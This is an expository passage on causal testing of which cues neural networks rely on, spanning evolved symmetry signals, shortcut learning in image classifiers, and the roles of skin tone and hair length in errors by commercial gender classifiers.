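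In 20 runs, the signals evolved to be significantly brighter than random patterns and more symmetrical, both under reflection and under quarter turns. This reproduced the original result. The rotational symmetry arose because it reduces the number of images the network has to recognise. A quarter turn leaves the central square of the pattern in place and moves the other 24 around in six groups of four. If the four squares in each group have the same colour, the pattern looks the same in all four orientations, so the network has to recognise only nine different images instead of 36.

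The mirror symmetry is more surprising, because these 36 presentations included no mirror images. It probably arises because the grid is coarse. In a pattern that looks the same after every quarter turn, 17 of the 25 squares automatically match their mirror images. The other eight form two groups of four that swap places under reflection, so the pattern lacks mirror symmetry only if the two groups differ in colour. Measured mirror symmetry would therefore be high even if nothing had favoured it.

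Because real objects don't turn in steps of 90 degrees, Bullock and Cliff showed each pattern in 16 orientations, 22.5 degrees apart, which raised the number of presentations to 144. The signals became more uniform and approached a single bright colour, although Bullock and Cliff had expected concentric circles, which look the same at every angle. The changes of position may explain this, because shifting a ring moves its edges onto different receptors, while the middle of a solid patch still covers many of the same ones.

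They also varied the starting signal, with 20 runs for each condition:

| Orientations shown | Starting signal | Signal after evolution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Random | Bright and symmetrical |
| 16 | Random | Bright, more uniform and with more rotational symmetry |
| 16, with mirror images added | Random | No significant difference from 16 orientations alone |
| 16 | Perfect mirror symmetry | No significant difference from a random start |
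| 16 | One random colour throughout | No significant difference from a random start, but bolder than at first |
| 16 | One bold colour throughout | No significant difference from a random start, sometimes a different bold colour |

The most informative run began with a signal that had perfect mirror symmetry. The signal lost its structure, although a process that favoured symmetry as such should have preserved it. Bullock and Cliff concluded that the supposed preference for symmetry was a preference for uniformity. The uniform signals were symmetrical only because a solid square of colour looks the same after any reflection or quarter turn.

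### Whether the networks prefer uniformity

This conclusion is sound about which signals evolve, but it has the same weakness as the one it replaced when taken as a claim about what the networks respond to. Two of the three patterns that the network had to reject, the white one and the black one, were perfectly uniform and symmetrical. A network that accepted every uniform pattern and rejected the random one would score 1 − 2/3, or one third, and so would a network that accepted every symmetrical pattern. To score highly, a network had to accept one particular signal and reject other patterns that were just as uniform. Uniform signals did well because a network can easily learn to recognise them from many angles, and it can do so without detecting uniformity.

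To test for causal use, an experimenter would have to stop the evolution and keep one network fixed. The experimenter could then rearrange the squares of a symmetrical signal from the runs with four orientations, which would destroy the symmetry but keep the same colours in the same amounts. A second pattern would have the original signal's symmetry but different colours. If the network accepted the second pattern and rejected the rearranged one, that would be evidence that it used symmetry. Bullock and Cliff report no test of this kind. They measured the signals, and a signal can be symmetrical without the network computing anything about symmetry. The six-input network of 1986, by contrast, gave the right answer for every symmetrical pattern.

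Bullock and Cliff found a simpler explanation for the bright colours in how the program made random changes. Each colour value had to stay between 0 and 1, and the program moved any value outside this range to the nearest limit. The changes had a standard deviation of 0.3, so a value of 0.9 had a 37 per cent chance of landing exactly on 1 whenever it changed. Once it reached 1, half of the changes left it there. Colours would therefore tend to drift towards the extremes even if brightness did not help recognition. Bullock and Cliff suspect that simple networks also respond more readily to extreme inputs, so the drift may be only part of the cause.

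Even the original symmetry depended on how random noise was handled. Suppose the output unit's activity is 0.45, it needs 0.5 to give a yes, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02. The noise will lift the activity over the threshold about 0.6 per cent of the time. If a change to the network raises the activity to 0.46, this increases to 2.3 per cent. Enquist and Arak's program calculated such probabilities exactly and could reward this small improvement. When Bullock and Cliff instead drew a random value for each trial, most small improvements made no difference to the score, and the final signals were only slightly more symmetrical than random ones.

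### Fish seen from both sides

In a personal communication mentioned in the 1996 report, Enquist defended the use of mirror images by arguing that an observer who sees one flank of a thin tropical fish and then the other sees a pattern followed by its reflection. In their published version, *The Role of 'Hidden Preferences' in the Artificial Co-evolution of Symmetrical Signals*, Bullock and Cliff reply that a fish swimming back and forth shows two patterns, one on each side. The two may be related, but nothing in the simulation represents how a body develops or explains why the patterns should match.

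The example also does not account for the symmetry between the left and right sides of the body, which biologists set out to explain. The head points left in a view of one flank and right in a view of the other, so a visual system that had to recognise both would favour a flank whose front half mirrored its back half, perhaps with a false eye near the tail.

Still, Bullock and Cliff did not test the situation that Enquist described. They added mirror images to the regime of 16 orientations, where the signals were already so close to uniform that reflection could hardly change them. A fairer test would show only the upright signal and its mirror image. With nine positions, that makes 18 presentations, but a symmetric signal would produce only nine different images, so mirror symmetry might well evolve and last. However, uniform signals would do just as well, and the result would apply only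 to animals that others see upright and in both mirror-image forms.

Bullock and Cliff considered other restrictions on viewing angle. If a signal is usually upright and sometimes tilts a little, neighbouring parts often fall on the same part of the retina, while distant parts seldom do. That favours gradual changes of colour over matching halves. Two common orientations 180 degrees apart would favour a pattern that looks the same upside down, but a fish would have to swim upside down half the time. They also considered whether a symmetrical body might impose its symmetry on the markings. If it does, the body plan already explains the symmetry, and a bias towards uniformity would only tend to erase the markings.

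### From simulated birds to faces

Claims about faces have the same ambiguities. Farzmahdi and colleagues have studied networks that respond similarly to left and right views of a head. That is, if x is an image, Rx its mirror image and f(x) the network's response, then f(x) and f(Rx) are similar. This does not show that the networks prefer symmetry, because the response to a lopsided face could still be higher than, lower than or equal to the response to a symmetrical one. The even-count rule of the previous section, for example, always gives the same answer for a row of inputs and its reverse, but it accepts many asymmetrical rows.

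A fairly simple mechanism can make a network respond alike to left and right profiles. Suppose one layer produces a map of activity over the image, and mirroring the image mirrors the map without changing its values. A later unit that adds up the whole map will then compute the same total for both profiles. No step compares one half of the face with the other, so a model that rates attractiveness could have this property and still give no weight to symmetry.

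To find out whether such a model uses symmetry, an experimenter has to make a face more symmetrical without changing anything else. The easiest method is to average the photograph x with its mirror image Rx, giving (x + Rx)/2. This makes the face perfectly symmetrical, but it also smooths the skin. A mole on one cheek becomes two, one on each cheek and each half as dark. If the fine variations in brightness on the two sides are independent and equally strong, averaging reduces their standard deviation by a factor of √2, or about 29 per cent. The model might therefore rate the blended face higher because of its smoother skin. Averaging also evens out lighting from one side and leaves faint double outlines where the two halves don't line up.

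Joining one half of a face to its own reflection keeps the skin texture but changes the proportions. If a 100-pixel-wide face is divided slightly off centre, into halves 48 and 52 pixels wide, the two composites will be 96 and 104 pixels wide. If the rating rises for one composite and falls for the other, the network could be responding to width.

A better experiment would vary shape and skin separately, using four versions of each face. One would be unaltered, one would have the eyes, nose, mouth and outline moved to symmetrical positions but keep the original skin texture, one would have blended skin but keep the original shape, and one would have both changes. A model that used only skin texture would give higher ratings to the two versions with blended skin, and the change of shape would not affect its ratings. The experimenter should also shift the features by the same amount without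 changing how asymmetrical the face is, because any distortion of a photograph may leave traces that affect the rating. A face-recognition network needs the same control, to show whether its embedding changes more when a face becomes more symmetrical than it does after an equally large shift of another kind.

Moving the features still leaves the confounder from the bird tails, which is closeness to the average. A face's difference from the average face has an asymmetrical part, of size a, and a symmetrical part, of size b, such as an unusually long nose. If the average face is symmetrical, the distance from it is √(a² + b²). Making the face symmetrical sets a to 0 and reduces the distance to b, so it always brings the face closer to the average. The experimenter can restore the original distance by exaggerating the long nose until the symmetrical part has grown from b to √(a² + b²). If the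 rating still rises, closeness to the average cannot be the reason. But the longer nose may itself affect the rating, so the experiment would need many faces that are unusual in different ways.

Tests of feature size need similar care, because enlarging a feature changes other things too. Making the eyes 10 per cent wider and taller increases their area by 21 per cent, adds white and dark pixels, and reduces the visible skin around them. It also moves the face's proportions away from the average if the eyes were average in size, and towards it if they were small. An experimenter would have to enlarge both small and large eyes, and check whether the rating keeps rising once they are larger than any in the training photographs. A steady rise up to that size would show that the model uses eye size, or something that changes with it. Only a rise beyond that size would correspond to the supernormal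 response that Enquist and Arak reported for tails.

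## Size, colour and shape as competing cues

In the bird simulations, a longer tail also meant more filled squares, so a network could have used either cue to tell the two species apart. When several cues predict the labels, the training data do not determine which one a network will rely on, and it is often one that nobody intended. Ducks usually appear on water, so a classifier can label most photographs of ducks correctly by recognising the water, but it may fail on a duck on land. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a network relies on a cue that works in the training data but fails when conditions change.

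If water were the best predictor of the label in the duck photographs, that would explain why a model relied on it. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) ruled out this explanation in their experiment by making all the cues predict the labels equally well. (DNNs are deep neural networks, which have many layers.) They modelled their test on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists use to measure how flexibly people change the rule they use to sort cards.

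### Training on agreement, testing on conflict

The training set in the illustration has three classes of drawn shapes. Every small shape belongs to class 1, every triangle to class 2 and every blue shape to class 3. The shapes within a class also match on the other two cues, so all the triangles have the same size and colour. A network can therefore label every training image correctly using size, shape or colour alone.

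The experimenters then show the trained network a small blue triangle, which cannot have appeared in training. An output of 1 means the network classified the image by size, 2 means by shape, and 3 means by colour.

One image is not enough, because a network might go by colour for triangles and by shape for everything else. Scimeca and colleagues therefore test every combination of cues. With K cues that each have L values, there are L^K combinations, and the unbiased accuracy for cue k is

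acc_k = (1/L^K) Σ P(f(X) = i_k)

where the sum runs over all the combinations, i_k is the class that cue k indicates, and f(X) is the network's answer for an image X with that combination. In words, it is the share of all combinations that the network classifies by that cue. Each network gets one score per cue.

A network that relies completely on colour scores 1 for colour. When each cue has three values, it still scores 1/3 for shape, because colour and shape indicate the same class in 9 of the 27 combinations of size, colour and shape. If each cue has only two values, an unused cue scores 1/2.

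A network cannot score high on two cues at once, because two three-valued cues agree in only a third of the combinations. In the other two thirds, an answer can match at most one of them, so the two scores add up to at most 2 × 1/3 + 2/3 = 4/3. A network that scores 0.43 for size, for example, can score at most about 0.90 for colour.

### Drawn shapes and photographs of faces

Scimeca and colleagues took the drawn shapes from DSprites, a collection of simple figures on a black background, and added colour. The cues were colour, shape, scale (the figure's size) and orientation, with three values each. They trained three kinds of network: a plain feedforward network, a 20-layer convolutional network called ResNet20, and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and combines information across them. Each kind was trained ten times, starting from different random weights.

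Colour was by far the strongest cue in all three networks, with an unbiased accuracy near 100 per cent. In the feedforward network and the transformer, the other three cues scored 33.3 per cent, the score of an unused cue. ResNet20 also used scale, shape and orientation, in that order. By the limit above, its colour score must have been below 100 per cent by at least as much as its scale score was above 33.3 per cent.

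These scores are good evidence of causal use. The test weights every combination of colour, shape, scale and orientation equally, so colour no longer varies with the other three, and the observed averages equal the averages after an intervention on these cues.

When the experimenters trained new networks on data in which colour varied at random and so no longer predicted the class, the networks relied most on scale, and the order of the remaining cues stayed the same. As with any retraining, this result describes the new networks, not the original ones.

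The faces came from UTKFace, a collection of photographs with labels for age, gender and ethnicity. Each cue had two values, because the gender labels had only two, so a network would score 50 per cent on a cue it didn't use. No cue dominated as colour had, but all three kinds of network favoured ethnicity most, then gender, then age. When ethnicity was not available as a cue, they favoured gender.

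The networks classified matching faces perfectly, yet no single cue had a score high enough to account for this. Scimeca and colleagues suggest that the networks had found another, unlabelled cue. This is plausible, since photographs of faces differ in many ways, but a combination of the labelled cues could also explain the result. Suppose a network's output follows the majority of three cues: age, gender and ethnicity. All three agree in two of the eight possible combinations, and in each of the other six, one cue disagrees with the other two. Each cue is in the minority twice, so each has an unbiased accuracy of 6/8, or 75 per cent, and the network still classifies every matching face correctly. An experimenter could look for an unlabelled cue by comparing faces with the same three labels, because a network that used only those labels would classify them all the same way.

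Scimeca and colleagues also say that networks tend to rely on skin colour, but their face test can't establish this. Ethnicity in these photographs varies together with hair, eye shape and many other features, and the experiment compared different people instead of changing the skin colour in one photograph. The same confounders affect claims about skin tone in deployed gender classifiers.

The preference for ethnicity appears consistent. In the follow-up paper *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) trained 100 networks of another type, ResNet-18, on each of three collections. All 100 scored highest on colour for the drawn shapes and on ethnicity for UTKFace. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, all 100 scored higher on pale skin than on an oval face. These figures count each network only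 by its best cue, so a network with 70 per cent accuracy on ethnicity and 65 per cent on gender would count entirely towards ethnicity. Average accuracy on new matching faces was 92 per cent for UTKFace.

Training can change this preference. The same study also rewarded networks for disagreeing with one another on a separate set of images whose cues conflicted. With the most effective version of this method on UTKFace, 38 of the 100 networks scored highest on gender or age, though average accuracy on faces whose cues matched fell to about 85 per cent.

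### Simple functions and the space of weights

The proposed cause is a simplicity bias. Each setting of a network's weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and each point determines a function from images to labels. Many points give the same function. If simple functions occupy much more of this space than complicated ones, training is more likely to end at a simple one.

A single threshold unit is a small example of this. It has two inputs, each −1 or 1, and is on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive. Suppose the weights and the bias b are chosen uniformly at random between −1 and 1. If |w₁| is greater than |w₂| + |b|, the unit copies the first input or its opposite. This happens with probability 1/6, so copying the first input occupies 1/12 of the parameter space. Being on only when both inputs are 1 occupies 1/16. The function that needs only one input therefore takes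 up a third more of the space than the one that needs both.

For larger networks, Scimeca and colleagues rely on earlier work by Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, who argue that the probability of getting a function f from random weights is at most roughly

2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b are constants (this b is not the bias above) and K(f) is the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. No procedure can calculate K(f) in general. Scimeca and colleagues estimated it by training ResNet20 networks of different widths and finding the smallest that could learn a cue with less than 1 per cent error on its training images. Colour needed 1,200 weights and other parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This is exactly the order in which ResNet20 had picked up the cues.

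They also measured how far a network's weights could move before it lost its cue. They first trained a ResNet20 on images where only one cue predicted the label, so that it relied on that cue. They then moved its weights by random amounts and retrained it on images where every cue predicted the label. Networks that had started with colour relied on colour again even after large shifts, while those that had started with another cue gradually switched to colour as the shifts grew. The distance was greatest for colour, followed by shape, scale and orientation.

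In another test they connected a network that relied on colour to one that relied on orientation by a path through the space of weights. Every network along the path classified the matching images almost perfectly, and most of them relied on colour.

This evidence fits the explanation but does not establish it. The estimate of complexity is nearly circular, because a cue that a small ResNet20 can learn will be easy for ResNet20. An independent measure of complexity would be more convincing. The formula gives only an upper limit on how common a function is, so a simple function could still be rare, and the formula describes random weights rather than trained ones. The length of a path is also a poor estimate of volume, because a path is a single curve in a space of very many dimensions.

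Some of the measurements do not quite match either. Shape ranked ahead of scale in the retraining test, but ResNet20 had picked up scale first. An appendix reports how steeply the error rises as the weights move away from a solution. The rise should be slowest for the preferred cues, but on faces it was fastest for gender, even though gender was preferred to age.

### Predictivity and availability

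Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. These two properties may decide which cue the network uses. Scimeca and colleagues had made the cues equally predictive, so any preference had to come from something like availability, whereas Hermann and colleagues varied both properties.

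The experimenters generated examples with two features. The core feature indicated the correct class 90 per cent of the time, and the shortcut feature did so no more often than that. Each feature contributed to a list of 100 input numbers, and the experimenters made the shortcut more available by scaling up its contribution. They measured how much more closely the network's answers followed the shortcut than the core feature. They then subtracted the same quantity for the statistically best classifier, because some reliance on a less predictive feature is sensible when it may add information.

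When two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on whichever was more available. With a large enough multiplier, they did so even when that feature was less predictive. The bias grew with the number of layers and was much weaker in linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs. In images of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class, ResNet18 relied more on the larger object, even when the smaller one was the better predictor.

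They also used the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats training as a simpler statistical problem, to derive a formula for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Let a be the multiplier of a feature and μ the distance of its class averages from zero, which increases with predictivity. A network with ReLU units, which pass on positive totals and replace negative ones with 0, is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ. Predictivities of 0.90 and 0.85 correspond to μ = 1.28 and μ = 1.04 when the features have a standard deviation of 1. The network would therefore be more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's multiplier was about 24 per cent larger. This is a rough guide because the derivation assumes that examples of the same class lie close together. The two sensitivities also differ only from the ninth derivative onwards, so the formula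 gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size in practice.

Program length alone does not easily explain these results. Multiplying a feature by 64 hardly lengthens the shortest program that reads it, yet it can change which feature a network relies on. Simplicity may be one of several things that make a cue available.

Hermann and colleagues found similar results with photographs. They trained ResNet18 to classify birds that mostly appeared against a typical background. Accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell further than the background's predictivity alone could explain. Making the bird larger, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour raised accuracy again. On CelebA, networks trained to label faces "attractive" were also more sensitive to smiling than its predictivity justified.

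A cue's availability and its correlation with the label are easier to separate in artificial data than to measure separately. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) estimates availability from a trained network's kernel and finds that the estimate increases with the correlation. When there are several shortcuts, the measure can also miss one that the network learns later than another.

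### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Many image classifiers no longer start from random weights. Someone takes a large network that has already learned from a huge collection of images, leaves its weights alone, and trains a small classifier on its internal activity. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, tested whether shortcuts persist in this arrangement. They laid an artificial texture over photographs of ten kinds of object and varied how often the texture matched the object's class. They then tested the classifiers on images where texture and object disagreed:

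| How often texture matched the class in training | Answers that followed the object | Answers that followed the texture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 per cent (chance) | 56.9 per cent | 4.9 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 50.8 per cent | 18.3 per cent |
| 75 per cent | 44.9 per cent | 29.3 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 11.4 per cent | 85.5 per cent |

In the last row, both cues predict the label perfectly, as in the experiment by Scimeca and colleagues, and the classifier again relies more on the simpler cue. Predictivity also matters a great deal, since in the other rows the classifier relies more on the object whenever the texture is unreliable. The figures are averages over seven kinds of input to the classifier, including raw pixels and features from the large pretrained models DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, so they do not establish how strong the effect is in any one model.

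Park and colleagues also trained whole networks from the start. Networks first trained on images whose textures predicted the label no better than chance followed texture in 7 per cent of cases where the cues conflicted. This rose to 83 per cent after one further pass through images with highly predictive textures, and to 100 per cent after 48 passes, so the early training did not stop the networks from later relying on texture.

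Most other recent work concerns texture and shape in ordinary photographs. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues created images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a keyboard with the skin of an elephant. Convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, classified these images mostly by texture, while people classified them by shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that texture had an advantage because it filled the whole image, including the background. They instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. They cut the image into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt local shape, and they smoothed surfaces while keeping most edges to reduce texture.

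| | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 76 per cent | 98 per cent | 100 per cent |
| ResNet50, basic training | 28 per cent | 80 per cent | 92 per cent |
| ResNet50, modern training | 62 per cent | 87 per cent | 95 per cent |
| Vision transformer | 64 per cent | 92 per cent | 98 per cent |
| CLIP vision transformer | 76 per cent | 95 per cent | 98 per cent |

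CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, came closest to people. Colour mattered little in these photographs, although it had dominated in the drawn shapes. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. So no fixed order of cues holds for every task.

Researchers still dispute whether ResNet50 relies more on shape than on texture. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that shuffling may cause a larger drop in accuracy simply because it destroys more information. They measured the damage by how much less clearly a fixed set of hand-designed image measurements separated the categories. At equal damage, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from distorting shapes. But damage that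 is equal on this scale may not be equal for a network. They also replaced the shuffling with a smooth distortion, so matching the damage is not the only difference between the two experiments. Their objection applies to comparisons between columns of the table, but not to those within a column, where every network received the same altered images, so CLIP's advantage over ResNet50 stands.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the conflict images were hard to recognise by either cue. The usual score is a ratio, so a network with 8 per cent correct by shape and 2 per cent by texture gets the same result as one with 80 and 20. With cleaner images and a score based on how highly the network ranked the correct label, ResNet50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 to 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference. All three OpenCLIP models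 showed a statistically significant preference for shape, whereas only one did on the older images. DINOv2 models favoured shape on both sets of images. However, the new collection has ten categories chosen for their shapes and ten others chosen for their textures, so the score also depends on how difficult each group is.

### The same answers from different networks

A conflict test shows which cue determines a network's answer when the cues point to different answers. Jiang and colleagues distinguish this from how much the network depends on that cue in ordinary images, where the cues usually point to the same answer and either may be enough. They also note that the network may still encode the other cue internally.

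One hypothetical network trained on the coloured shapes discards shape in its early layers and passes on only colour. A second computes both and adds them at the end, with ten times as much weight on colour. Colour decides every answer in both networks, so both have an unbiased accuracy of 1 for colour and 1/3 for shape. A probe could predict shape from the later layers of the second network but not from those of the first. If an experimenter overwrote the internal colour signal with a neutral value, the second network would start to classify by shape, while the first would give the same answer to every image.

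## Skin tone and hair length in gender classifiers

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, that label a face as female or male. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, because most collections of test photographs contained few dark-skinned people. All three programs were least accurate on darker-skinned women. Two were most accurate on lighter-skinned men, and the third on darker-skinned men.

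These results show only an association between errors and group membership. The portraits had similar lighting, poses and resolution, so those probably don't explain the errors. But most of the darker-skinned people were of African descent and most of the lighter-skinned people were of European descent, so skin tone varied together with face shape, hairstyle, makeup and clothing. Any of these could have caused the errors. The high accuracy on darker-skinned men doesn't rule out skin tone as the cause, because a classifier that used dark skin as evidence that someone is a man would mislabel darker-skinned women and still label darker-skinned men correctly.

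The association also appears in other programs. In *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021) found that later programs from Microsoft and Amazon correctly classified about 95.9 and 96.7 per cent of the darker-skinned women in the same portraits, but they warn that the vendors may have trained on those portraits after the publicity. On a separate collection of mugshot-style photographs, both programs and the researchers' own classifier were least accurate on African-American women.

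Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani (2020), in *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, took networks already trained on other images and trained them further on labelled faces. One of their training sets had 1,134 Black women and 1,117 White women, yet average accuracy was 60.6 per cent on Black women and 70.0 per cent on White women. So a shortage of Black women relative to White women did not cause the gap, at least at that stage of training.

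### Changing the brightness of skin

Testing the effect of skin tone itself requires changing it in a photograph and running the same classifier again. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues did this with IBM's classifier in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018). The terms of use kept them from working with the original portraits, so they collected 1,204 similar ones from the same six countries and sorted them into dark-skinned and light-skinned. The classifier was right about 82.5 per cent of the dark-skinned women, 98.5 per cent of the light-skinned women, and more than 99 per cent of the men in each group.

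IBM's program also returned a score from 0 to 1, with scores above 0.5 meaning "male", so the researchers could detect changes too small to alter the label. They described each pixel by its luminance (roughly, its brightness) and two numbers for its tint. Skin tint hardly differed between dark-skinned and light-skinned faces, so they changed only the luminance, in two ways.

In the simpler method, called a mode shift, they found the most common luminance among a face's skin pixels, chose a new value for it, and added the difference to the image. If the most common value was 90 and the new one 150, for example, they added 60. As written, their formula applies to every pixel, so the hair and background become lighter too. The results often looked unnatural.

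The other method, optimal transport, starts from a target distribution of skin luminance, such as that of a lighter-skinned person. It finds the image that has this distribution and otherwise differs as little as possible from the original. The faces looked more realistic, but each took up to a minute to compute, so the researchers used only ten targets. With both methods, they averaged the scores of all the lightened or darkened versions of a face and compared the average with the score of the original face.

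| | Mode shift | Optimal transport |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Dark-skinned women, lightened** | | |
| Scores that changed by no more than 0.1 | 86.6 per cent | 76.6 per cent |
| Average change in score, 95 per cent confidence interval | −0.013 to 0.015 | −0.071 to −0.003 |
| Labels that became correct | 5 of 212 | 9 of 212 |
| **Light-skinned women, darkened** | | |
| Scores that changed by no more than 0.1 | 96.3 per cent | 92.1 per cent |
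| Average change in score, 95 per cent confidence interval | −0.010 to 0.001 | −0.035 to 0.016 |
| Labels that became wrong | 0 of 296 | 2 of 296 |

Muthukumar and colleagues' conclusion that skin type by itself has a minimal effect on the label is a little too strong. One of the four confidence intervals narrowly excludes zero, and the change is in the direction one would expect if dark skin counted as a sign of a man. Nine of the 212 women are 4.2 per cent, or about a quarter of the 16-point gap, and five women are about 15 per cent of it. These shares are upper limits on the net improvement, because the researchers do not report how many women's labels changed from correct to wrong. Skin luminance may therefore account for a small part of the gap, but not most of it.

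Some influence of skin tone could also be hard to see in the scores, since most of them were very close to 0 or 1. A fall from 0.999 to 0.98, for example, is a small change in score but cuts the odds in favour of "male" from 999:1 to 49:1. Such a shift would do little to explain the errors, because the label stays the same, but it would count against a claim that the program ignores skin tone altogether.

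Skin tone also involves more than luminance. Adding 60 to every pixel does not change the difference in luminance between the lips and the cheeks, unless some values reach the upper limit of 255. A classifier that relied on this contrast would hardly respond to the mode shift, even if the contrast differs between dark-skinned and light-skinned people.

### How much the hair explains

Muthukumar and colleagues noticed that most of the dark-skinned women whom the program had labelled "male" had short hair. They sorted all the women by hair length and found these accuracies:

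| | Dark-skinned women | Light-skinned women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short hair | 75 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Long hair | 92 per cent | 99.5 per cent |
| Share with short hair | 72 per cent | 46 per cent |

Short hair goes with lower accuracy in both groups, and it was more common among the dark-skinned women. We can estimate how much of the gap comes from this difference in the mix. Weighting the accuracies by the shares gives

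0.72 × 75 + 0.28 × 92 = 79.8 per cent for dark-skinned women

0.46 × 90 + 0.54 × 99.5 = 95.1 per cent for light-skinned women

which is a gap of 15.4 points. If only 46 per cent of the dark-skinned women had had short hair, with the accuracies unchanged, their total would have been 0.46 × 75 + 0.54 × 92 = 84.2 per cent. The gap would have shrunk by 4.4 points, or 29 per cent. Doing it the other way round, by giving the light-skinned women the dark-skinned women's mix, lowers their total to 92.7 per cent and closes 16 per cent of the gap. So the different mix accounts for somewhere between a sixth and three tenths of it.

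The estimate is rough because the figures don't quite agree. The weighted totals should equal the overall accuracies of 82.5 and 98.5 per cent, but both are about three points lower. The study's text gives the number of mislabelled dark-skinned women as 33, while the overall accuracy implies about 37 and the table about 43. The gap is nearly the same size in both calculations, so the conclusion that most of it remains doesn't depend on which figures are right.

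This calculation describes an association. Women with short hair may also wear less makeup or be older, and sorting by hair length doesn't separate these features. Muthukumar and colleagues knew of no way to change the hair in a portrait without changing anything else, so they cropped the hair out of the photographs and trained new classifiers on the cropped faces. One of these correctly classified 66.3 per cent of dark-skinned women and 80.6 per cent of light-skinned women. Another, built on a more modern network, scored 82.5 and 97.6 per cent for the same groups in one version and 75.4 and 95.5 per cent in another. The gap between the two groups remained without the hair, and the researchers concluded that hair length was not causing it.

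The cropped faces show that features other than hair are enough to produce a gap of this size. IBM's program could still have used hair, because a retrained classifier may rely on features that the original did not need.

After apparently ruling out skin type and hair length, the researchers looked for other features. They trained their own network on the celebrity photographs in CelebA and searched each portrait for a small part that was enough for the network to give the same label. For women it was mostly the lips, eyes and cheeks, and for men the nose and forehead. They suggest that the errors come from differences in facial structure between ethnic groups and from the heavy makeup of celebrities in the training data. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from a different network, and nobody altered the lips or makeup of a mislabelled woman to see whether her label changed.

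Krishnan and colleagues also suspected facial structure. They marked 68 points on each face, sorted the faces into two clusters by the positions of these points, and found 92 per cent of the Black faces in the same cluster. When they clustered only Black faces, 88 per cent of the women and 65 per cent of the men were in the same cluster. They took this as a sign that Black women resemble Black men in face shape, but they don't report this comparison for any other group, so the overlap may not be unusual. A difference in face shape between groups is also not evidence that a classifier uses face shape.

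### Grids of matched synthetic faces

Hair length is easier to change on its own in a synthetic face than in a real person's. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, used StyleGAN2, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic picture of a face. Each list is a point in a space with many dimensions, and nearby points give similar faces. If hair length increases along some direction in this space, moving a point in that direction should lengthen the hair and leave the rest of the face roughly unchanged.

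To find the directions, Balakrishnan and colleagues generated 5,000 faces, paid people to rate features such as hair length, skin tone and perceived gender, and fitted a linear model that predicts each rating from a face's position. The model's weights for a rating give the direction in which that predicted rating rises fastest. But the directions for different features are not perpendicular, so a step along one also changes the ratings of others. Suppose there are only two dimensions, and the direction is (1, 0) for hair length and (0.6, 0.8) for femininity. A step changes each predicted rating by its dot product with that rating's direction. A step of (1, 0) lengthens the hair by 1 but also makes the face more feminine by 0.6. A step of (1, −0.75) lengthens the hair just as much and changes femininity by 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Balakrishnan and colleagues corrected all their directions in this way.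 Before the correction, shortening the hair visibly made faces more masculine, and afterwards it did not.

The researchers started each grid at a random point and moved it until the predicted skin tone, hair length and gender were all neutral. They then took one step in each direction for skin tone and gender. For hair length, they used the neutral length and one step shorter. This gave 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 faces, one for each combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. They made 1,000 such grids.

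The researchers did not assume that the generator had produced the faces they requested, so five people rated every face on eight scales: the three features of the grid, facial hair, age, makeup, smiling and how fake the picture looked. In one grid, the raters saw a man where the generator was supposed to have produced a woman, and the researchers counted that face as a man. An error therefore meant that the classifier disagreed with the raters.

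They removed faces that looked fake or that people could not clearly place in either category, then removed children and teenagers. This left 5,335 of the 8,000 faces, so at least a third of the grids must have lost one or more of their eight faces. The remaining faces were much better balanced than real photographs, but no longer perfectly matched.

### The average effect of each feature

The quantity that Balakrishnan and colleagues wanted is the average treatment effect, a term from statistics. In a drug trial, it is the difference between the average outcome if everyone took the drug and the average outcome if nobody did. Here the outcome e is 1 if the classifier makes an error and 0 if it doesn't, and the treatment is a feature x, such as dark skin:

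ATE = E[e | do(x = 1)] − E[e | do(x = 0)]

If the grids had been perfect, this would simply be the error rate on dark-skinned faces minus the rate on light-skinned ones. Because the other features still varied a little, the researchers adjusted for them with a regression,

e = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + noise

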